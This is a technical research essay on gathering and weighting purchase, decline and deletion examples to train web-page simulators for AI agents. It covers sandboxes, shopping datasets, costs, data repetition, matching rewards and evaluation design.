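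**Payment test modes** can supply examples of declined cards. Stripe, which processes payments for online shops, lets sellers run their checkout in a sandbox where no money moves. Stripe's *Testing* lists fake card numbers that trigger a successful payment, a decline, a fraud warning or an extra security check by the bank. According to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, sellers can also simulate refunds and disputes, and move time forward to see how a subscription changes.

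An outsider can't put someone else's shop into test mode, so researchers need their own shop or a cooperative seller. A replica that used test mode would have the real payment form and errors instead of the builder's guess at them. Test mode wouldn't show how often banks decline cards, because the collector determines each result by choosing the card number.

If the card number stays in the recording, a model can learn to predict the outcome from its digits, which won't work for real customers. Collectors should replace every number with the same placeholder. They should also turn on or add customer emails, since Stripe doesn't send receipts from a sandbox by default. A payment blocked as too risky returns the same response as any other failed charge, so the shop's reply may not reveal the cause. This ambiguity is worth keeping because it is realistic.

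**A staging copy** is a version of a site that its owner keeps for testing. O'Reilly's *Climbing Out of the Sandbox*, from an old guide for eBay developers, describes one where outsiders could create accounts, list items, bid and check out without paying eBay's fees. The copy was often a few months behind the live site, but it came from eBay. For a simulator, an outdated copy of the real rules is usually better than a new replica whose builder had to guess them.

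**A hand-written reply** is the easiest to produce and the least informative. *WAREX* (2025) shows how to deliver one, using a program between the browser and the server to rewrite selected responses, for example to show a server error or a pop-up. Combined with interception, this could produce a confirmation page for an order that the shop never received, but the order would be missing if the agent then opened the real order history. Hand-written replies are better suited to failures that don't change the site's data, such as a temporary server outage.

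### Records from site owners and shoppers

The cheapest source might be records of purchases that people would have made anyway, but published shopping data tends to stop before the confirmation page or omit pages altogether.

Site owners have the largest records. *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026) uses a public log from one online retailer, released by the search company Coveo, with about 36 million events from 4.9 million sessions. The release omits the search text, product descriptions, images and the retailer's name. These omissions protect the retailer and its customers, but they make it impossible to reconstruct what a customer saw.

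Volunteers can provide the pages too. *OPeRA* (Wang, Lu et al., 2025) collected 692 sessions from 51 Amazon customers, who installed a browser plugin and were asked to shop normally for four weeks. The plugin saved the page's HTML and a screenshot for each action. To protect the shoppers, it did not record login pages, account profiles or checkout details. *OPeRA* instead infers a purchase from a click on "Buy now", "Proceed to checkout" or "Set subscription". Some of those shoppers may have abandoned the order on the next page, and the confirmation is missing in every case.

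Amazon researchers Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) published a larger dataset, ShopCART, in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* It contains 31,865 sessions from 3,526 customers who had opted in to data collection. About 14% of the sessions (4,432) end with a purchase action, so they don't include the page showing its result.

ShopCART also has a different purpose from a simulator's training data. With *h*ₜ as the history up to and including action *a*ₜ, the log-probability of a session splits into three parts:

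$$\log P(\text{session}) = \log P(s_0) + \sum_t \log P(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, s_t) + \sum_t \log P(s_{t+1} \mid h_t).$$

The terms for actions describe the user, while the terms for pages after *s*₀ describe the site. (The history is empty at the first step.) Lu and colleagues leave the page text out of the training loss, so their models learn to predict a customer's next action. Someone could train a simulator on the same sessions by including the pages in the loss and leaving out the actions. Its training data would contain many searches and product pages, but the loss would have no term for the page that follows each final purchase.

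Shopify's *SIMTRACE* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tries to make private shopping records shareable. It reduces real sessions to general actions such as "search", "add" and "checkout", scrambles the identifiers, and replaces each product with a category and a price range. A coding agent builds a simulated copy of the shop, with invented product names and images. A second agent then follows the anonymised sessions in the copy and records new ones, including the pages. The published set has 1,513 sessions from five simulated shops.

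Adding this data raised next-action accuracy by 11.0% over training on real data alone. The real data was only 50 OPeRA sessions, so the gain mainly shows that synthetic sessions help when real ones are scarce. Next-action accuracy also measures how well a model predicts what users do, not how sites respond. The recordings include pages, so they could train a simulator, but it would learn how the copies behave rather than how the live sites do.

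It wouldn't learn what follows a payment either. In SimTrace, "checkout" means the user proceeds to checkout, and the nine areas the coding agent is told to copy include the cart but no payment or confirmation page. The original activity logs can't supply these pages because they don't contain the pages customers saw.

Records from a few shops aren't enough, as one of SimTrace's errors shows. On the source sites, a search button opened the search box, but on Amazon it submitted the query. The model trained only on synthetic sessions applied the first behaviour to Amazon and put the actions in the wrong order. "Delete" buttons probably differ between sites too.

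None of these datasets includes completed purchases with the pages that followed, or account changes with their results. Site owners could help without releasing any customer's pages. For example, a shop could publish the percentages of orders that it confirms, that banks decline, and that it later cancels. A handful of real purchases would be too few to estimate those percentages well.

### Privacy, terms and harm to sellers

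OPeRA reasonably skipped checkout, since a confirmation page may show a name, an address and part of a card number. On other pages, OPeRA masked such details automatically and then checked the results by hand. The same approach could work for confirmation pages if the replacements were consistent. If the masking program invented different addresses for the checkout and confirmation pages, a simulator would learn that placing an order changes the delivery address.

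Mailboxes are harder to collect from, because a volunteer can't consent on behalf of the people who wrote the messages. Test accounts with invented correspondence avoid this problem.

Terms of service rule out some ways of collecting these transitions. Stripe's agreement prohibits sellers from testing in live mode with real payment details, so a team that runs its own shop can't test the checkout by paying with its own cards. The team could buy from other shops as a customer, but ordering a thousand items intending to return them could breach a shop's returns policy. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to respect site policies and avoid high-volume automated traffic, even when they block the final request.

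A refund doesn't remove all the harm to the seller, since another customer may find the lamp out of stock before the cancellation arrives. Disputing the charge with the bank is worse, because Stripe takes the amount and a fee from the seller and doesn't return the fee even if the seller wins. Collectors should agree on refunds with sellers in advance. But sellers should leave the ordering system unchanged, because exempting collectors from fraud screening would make the recordings less realistic.

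### A budget for 1,000 refunded purchases

Suppose a team buys 1,000 lamps at $48 each from sellers who have agreed to take part, cancels every order and records the pages that follow. All prices and rates below are assumptions. The estimate allows ten minutes per purchase, to cover the 266-second median in ClawBench, the cancellation and a look at the order history.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
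|---|---|---|
| Buying, cancelling and recording | 10 minutes per order at $25 an hour | $4,167 |
| Checking for personal data | 5 minutes per recording at $25 an hour | $2,083 |
| Card fees that sellers don't get back | 3% plus $0.30 per order | $1,740 |
| Payment to sellers for their time | $3 per order | $3,000 |
| Postage | 20% of orders ship before cancellation, at $16 for both directions | $3,200 |
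| Failed refunds | 5% of orders, at $48 each | $2,400 |
| **Total** | | **$16,590** |

That is about $17 per purchase, much less than keeping the lamps would cost. The estimate depends heavily on how quickly sellers ship. If every order left the warehouse before the cancellation arrived, the total would rise to about $29,400. The team also needs about $9,600 in cash, because that much would be tied up at any time with 20 purchases per working day and refunds that take ten working days.

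The money would buy up to 1,000 real confirmation pages but few declined payments, since the buyers would be using cards that work. Any declines that did occur wouldn't represent those of ordinary customers well, because ordinary customers have different cards and balances. Payment test modes can show what a decline looks like for much less, and sellers' own records are a better source for how often declines happen.

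Recording purchases that people already intend to make would be cheaper. Assuming volunteers receive $5 per recorded purchase and the checks cost the same as above, 1,000 purchases would cost about $7,100 and put no extra burden on sellers. OPeRA's cleaned data has 321 purchase clicks, or about six per contributing shopper over four weeks. At that rate, the team would need to recruit at least 160 active shoppers to record 1,000 purchases over four weeks, and more if some of OPeRA's clicks didn't lead to an order. If most of these shoppers used Amazon, the team would still have to pay for purchases at smaller shops.

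Deletions are even cheaper to collect. Assuming each takes five minutes, 1,000 deletions of invented files in test accounts would cost about $2,100 in wages. There would be no sellers to compensate and no customers' data to mask.

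## Training simulators on the added transitions

Suppose that sandboxed websites and careful collection on live sites have produced 5,000 destructive transitions, and a developer includes them in a corpus of one million. They make up 0.5% of it. If the training program draws each of them ten times as often as an ordinary transition, their share of the training examples rises to

$$\frac{10 \times 5{,}000}{995{,}000 + 10 \times 5{,}000} \approx 4.8\%.$$

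A share of 20% would take a factor of about 50.

These percentages are shares of transitions, but the training loss adds up over every token of the predicted pages, and confirmation pages are often short. If confirmation pages averaged 500 tokens and ordinary pages 3,000, the 4.8% of transitions would supply only about 0.8% of the tokens. The developer should therefore calculate the share of tokens before choosing a factor.

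### How often to repeat a small set

Drawing an example ten times as often means training on the same page ten times, which encourages the model to memorise it. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, measured this in more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a scarce kind of text with a plentiful one, such as German with English. They calculate the number of repetitions as

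$$r = \frac{h \, D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}},$$

where *h* is the scarce text's share of training, *D*_total is the total amount of training text and *D*_target is the amount of unique scarce text. The best value of *r* reached 15 to 20, compared with a usual rule of thumb of about four when the whole corpus repeats. The fresh English text kept the models from overfitting to the German.

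Ten repetitions would be within that range, but larger models overfitted sooner, and the largest model in these experiments had 805 million parameters, a tenth as many as the smallest WebWorld model. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated data. Qwen-AgentWorld is a mixture-of-experts model, but WebWorld isn't.

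A simulator that overfits might show the replica's $48 lamp on the confirmation page of a shoe shop. Adding varied examples is a better remedy than repeating the same ones. When Sedova and colleagues selected text by quality, training on the top 10% eventually gave a much lower loss than repeating the top 1% (2.33 compared with 2.80). For a web simulator, this would mean adding related actions that users can undo, such as moving a file or saving a draft.

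*Repetition Mismatch* (2026) warns that small trial runs can be misleading about the effects of repetition. If the developer tests the 4.8% share on a tenth of the corpus but uses all 5,000 destructive transitions, each appears about once instead of ten times, so the trial can't reveal overfitting in the full run. The trial should use only 500 of them to match the full run's repetition. It should also test several repetition factors, because more repetition doesn't always do more harm. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which repeating a medium-sized subset a moderate number of times did more damage than repeating a smaller subset more often.

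A share can also be too small to have any effect. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. When the biographies made up 20% of the mix, a model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of them, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times. That threshold shouldn't carry over directly to simulators, since larger models need a smaller share and a simulator has to learn a pattern rather than thousands of unrelated facts, but a developer still can't assume that a 0.5% share will have any effect.

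An alternative is to save the destructive transitions for a short final stage of training. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that such a stage works better with general data mixed in, even when only the specialised task matters. For a model that chooses actions on websites, adding general instruction-following data raised accuracy by up to 4.5%. If general data made up three quarters of the stage, the 5,000 destructive transitions would need 15,000 ordinary ones.

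A final training stage can change a simulator a lot, so one with the wrong mix of outcomes could seriously damage it. After Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned WebWorld on about 1,000 examples with written-out reasoning, its answers became roughly half as long.

### Which outcomes to include

If all 5,000 transitions are successes, sampling them ten times as often only makes the simulator more likely to predict success. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict the results of machine-learning programs without running them. It keeps failed runs in the training data because a model trained only on successful runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where a prediction could prevent the most wasted work.

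The added set needs at least these examples besides successes:

- **Refusals**, some with a visible cause, such as an expired card, and some with a hidden one, such as a low balance.
- **Cancellations**, where the agent clicks "Cancel" in the dialog and the contract stays in the list.
- **Confirmation dialogs**, where the click on "Delete" changes nothing yet.
- **Harmless lookalikes**, such as a "Checkout" button that only opens the order form.

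Sampling only the failed orders more often changes the proportions of outcomes in the training data. If 4,000 orders go through and 1,000 fail, sampling the failures ten times as often gives the simulator 10,000 failures and 4,000 successes, so it will predict that 71% of orders fail instead of 20%. Sampling every order ten times as often leaves the proportions unchanged.

Researchers may still want to record many refusals, because there are more kinds of refusal than of success. They can correct the proportions by weighting the examples. Suppose they record 2,500 successes and 2,500 refusals, but 80% of real orders succeed. Giving each success a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each refusal a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 restores the real proportions. This requires an estimate of the real success rate, which a sandbox can't supply.

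*Qwen-AgentWorld* suggests a way around this when the simulator is used to train agents. Its simulator can take instructions about what should happen, such as an installation running out of disk space. A web simulator could receive the instruction "the bank declines this card", and an ordinary program could control how often that instruction is sent. Developers could then change the refusal rate without retraining the simulator. In the Qwen team's experiments, training agents with deliberately difficult simulations raised scores by 12.3 points on MCPMark, a test of tool use, and 16.3 on WideSearch, a test of web research. But an agent that consults the simulator before a real purchase still needs realistic probabilities from it.

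### Can a few thousand examples change a simulator?

Xiao and colleagues tested how well WebWorld adapts to environments other than websites. They fine-tuned WebWorld and an ordinary Qwen3 model on the same 1,500 or 3,000 samples, then scored each on factual accuracy and believability. The table gives the average of the two scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Environment | Qwen3, 1,500 samples | WebWorld, 1,500 samples | Qwen3, 3,000 samples | WebWorld, 3,000 samples |
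|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software services | 0.088 | 0.299 | 0.258 | 0.292 |
| Code | 0.147 | 0.396 | 0.196 | 0.471 |
| Games | 0.253 | 0.473 | 0.374 | 0.522 |
| Desktop interfaces | 0.322 | 0.705 | 0.511 | 0.719 |

The gap between 0.322 and 0.705 shows that training on websites made it easier to learn about desktops. Xiao and colleagues give no score for WebWorld from before the fine-tuning, so how much the 1,500 samples helped it is unknown. Added data had the clearest effect on Qwen3, whose desktop score rose by 0.189 with another 1,500 samples, while WebWorld's rose by only 0.014.

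The desktop test is fairly demanding because the training samples came from Windows and macOS and the test samples from Ubuntu. The games result is less reliable because one of the test files has the same name and number of samples as a training file.

These tests are only an analogy for purchases and deletions. A model that is new to desktops has a whole format to learn, so the first samples bring large gains. WebWorld has already learned what web pages look like, but it may mispredict the effects of particular buttons. Its earlier training contains many similar clicks that led to the next page, and the new examples have to override that pattern. The desktop samples also made up the entire fine-tuning set, rather than 0.5% or 5% of it.

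The number of training sessions a text simulator needs varies by environment. Li and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 sessions in games with fixed rules, but kept improving up to about 70,000 in WebShop. Much of the difficulty in WebShop comes from its varied search results, which a simulator doesn't need in order to predict a deletion. A simulator trained jointly on 1,000 sessions from each of several environments was usually more accurate than simulators trained separately, so adding ordinary shopping data might help a simulator learn from a small set of orders.

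### Learning from the action not taken

After "Delete this file?", the pages that follow "Confirm" and "Cancel" may differ by one row. If a page has 3,000 tokens and the row has 30, ordinary training puts only about 1% of its predicted tokens into the difference that matters. The method in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* concentrates on that difference:

1. The researchers take existing recordings from five WebArena sites and merge pages that occur in more than one session.
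2. Where sessions took different actions from the same page, they collect the actions and the pages that followed.
3. The simulator receives the starting page, the earlier history and one of the actions, and describes the page it expects in its own words.
4. A judge model receives this description and two real pages, one that followed the action and one that followed a different action. It doesn't see the starting page or the action.
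5. The simulator earns a reward if the judge picks the right page, and reinforcement learning makes such descriptions more likely.

The recordings contained 7,730 pages with more than one action, which gave 30,920 pairs for training and testing. The table shows how often the judge picked the right page on the test pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

| Simulator | Right page |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 49.4% |
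| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 62.9% |
| WebWorld-8B | 70.2% |
| WebDreamer-7B, from Gu, Zhang and colleagues | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the same data to write the full page | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by matching | 80.8% |

The result held with two other judges. The comparison with full-page training is less convincing than it looks, because the full-page version did no better than guessing. WebWorld also writes full pages and scored 70.2%, so the format alone can't explain that poor result.

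The predictions also helped agents. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, GPT-4o completed 21.8% of tasks when it proposed five actions and chose one, and 28.5% when it also saw each action's predicted result before choosing. The researchers didn't run this test with WebWorld's predictions, so it doesn't show which simulator helps an agent more.

In one of their examples, an agent opened a dropdown to choose a forum for a post, a step before the lasting action of publishing it. WebDreamer predicted that the site would publish the post, while the simulator trained by matching predicted a list of forums.

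The description "the dialog closes and the file list appears" fits both the page after "Confirm" and the page after "Cancel", so the judge has to guess between them. "The contract is no longer in the list" earns the reward because it fits only the page after "Confirm". This reward should also discourage a simulator from ignoring the action, although the results for deletions and posts aren't separated from those for other clicks.

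Matching is much less suitable for teaching a simulator how often an order fails. Suppose 80% of orders go through, the alternative page is the shop's front page, and the judge guesses whenever the description fits neither page. A simulator that always predicts a confirmation gets an average reward of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. One that predicts refusals at the true rate of 20%, without knowing which orders will fail, is right in 68% of cases and gets 0.68 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.84. The reward therefore favours never predicting a refusal. Developers could use matching to teach what each button does, but they would need ordinary training on weighted outcomes to keep the probabilities realistic.

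Merging pages from old recordings can also cause state aliasing, because identical pages can have different database states behind them. Restoring a sandbox to the same saved copy before each action avoids this.

### When not to trust a prediction

Some predictions will remain unreliable however the developer mixes the data. A simulator could flag these cases, much as pessimistic methods from offline reinforcement learning penalise unfamiliar actions. Confidence is difficult to measure in language models because two predictions of the same page can differ in wording. *MLE-World* avoids this by having its model predict a category of result, such as the type of error, and using the category probabilities to measure confidence. A web simulator could first choose between "confirmed", "declined", "out of stock" and "dialog", then write the page. This would flag uncertain predictions but miss mistakes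 made with high confidence.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, tested a stricter rule on software tools. An agent proposes a command, and Qwen-AgentWorld suggests a revision and predicts its consequences. The system accepts the revision only if

$$S - B - \xi > 0,$$

where *S* is the predicted benefit, *B* is a limit on the simulator's error and *ξ* allows for error in estimating the benefit. Otherwise the agent keeps its original command. The table gives success rates on three sets of tasks with Llama-3.1-8B as the agent.

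| Rule | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent's command | 69.1% | 65.0% | 56.3% |
| Always accept the revision | 22.5% | 66.7% | 63.2% |
| Accept only if the benefit exceeds the possible error | 78.1% | 98.6% | 98.1% |

The same simulator seriously hurt the agent's performance on BFCL v4 when the agent always followed it, but helped when the agent followed it selectively. The rule for selective use would need to change for purchases. If the agent's original action is "Place order", keeping that action is not a safe default, so the agent should stop or ask the user.

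The limit *B* also needs to be calibrated separately. Zhu and colleagues set it from past examples so that the error exceeds it in at most a chosen share of similar cases. If that share is 5% and purchases make up 1% of the cases, the error could exceed *B* for every purchase and the limit would still meet its target. Calibrating on purchases alone would require at least 19 purchases with known results.

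Considering more candidate actions doesn't solve the problem. In tests with the board game Diplomacy, *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports that as the agent considered more moves, the benefit a language model predicted grew but the actual benefit didn't. An agent that picks the move with the highest predicted benefit tends to pick the one the model overestimates most. The model didn't know what the other players would do, much as a web simulator doesn't know what the bank will do.

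When used to train agents, the simulator could instead pass certain actions to a program with fixed rules. The program keeps a small record of the basket, stock, orders and card balance. When the agent clicks "Place order", the program checks the rules, updates the record and sends the result to the simulator, which only writes the page that shows it.

Researchers have tested parts of this arrangement. In StateAliasBench, a fixed rule determined the effect of an earlier deletion, and the simulator only drew the screen. On the 500 sandboxed sites with marked events, a model instead proposes the changes and a program checks them.

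The program has to recognise the action first, and it can get this wrong, as the models did when they mistook "Checkout" for a purchase. The arrangement also works only where the developer can invent the shop's data, so a flag is better before a real purchase.

### Checking that the training transfers

A simulator can score well on new orders from a shop it trained on simply by remembering that shop. The test in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* has this weakness, since its training and test pages come from the same five sites. Developers should keep some whole sites out of training, and some whole kinds of action:

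| Left out of training | What a good score would show |
|---|---|
| Some orders from each shop | The simulator has learned these shops |
| Several whole shops | It can predict orders in an unfamiliar shop |
| All account closures, on every site | It can predict a destructive action from related ones |
| Account closures and the sites used to test them | It can do this on an unfamiliar site |

The excluded sites should come from different builders. Otherwise a good score will partly measure how well the simulator has learned one builder's mistakes.

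There is some evidence that simulators can generalize beyond their training data. Li and colleagues tested their simulator of household tasks with new layouts and types of room, and agents' success rates inside it stayed close to those in the real game. The Qwen team applied reinforcement learning to a model using only simulated command lines, and its predictions for search, coding and other software tools also improved. However, the new rooms follow the same game rules as the old ones, while a new storage service may delete files differently from the services in the training data.

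The number of sites matters more than the number of clicks. Suppose a test has 200 deletions, ten from each of 20 sites, and the correlation between results on the same site is 0.5. The test is only about as informative as 36 deletions from 36 different sites.

For a fair comparison, the developer should train one copy of the simulator on the 5,000 destructive transitions and another on 5,000 ordinary transitions from the same sandboxes, with the same number of repetitions. Otherwise, an improvement could come from extra training on those sites. The developer should also test both copies on ordinary pages to check that the simulator hasn't started to predict refusals and dialogs everywhere.

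A few real executions can then show whether the sandboxes were realistic. Zhu and colleagues demonstrate the value of such targeted tests with pairs of small artificial worlds that had identical records of past behaviour and differed only in the effect of one untried action. From the records alone, they correctly identified whether the agent's decision rule or the simulator was at fault 50.25% of the time, which is about chance. Testing the relevant action raised this to 100%.

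For websites, 30 orders from 30 real shops would cost about $500 at the earlier estimate of $17 each, and deletions in test accounts would cost less. The developer should record the simulator's predictions before placing the orders and keep the results out of all later training. If the simulator gets 27 of the 30 right, its true accuracy on such shops could be anywhere from about 74% to 98%. That range is narrow enough to reveal a large drop in accuracy from the sandboxes, but 30 orders will include too few refusals to check how well the simulator predicts them.

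If the simulator does well on unfamiliar sandboxes but badly on real sites, the sandboxes probably differ from real sites in ways that affect its predictions, and recording more sessions in them won't help. If it does badly on both, the training data probably covers too few sites or kinds of action.
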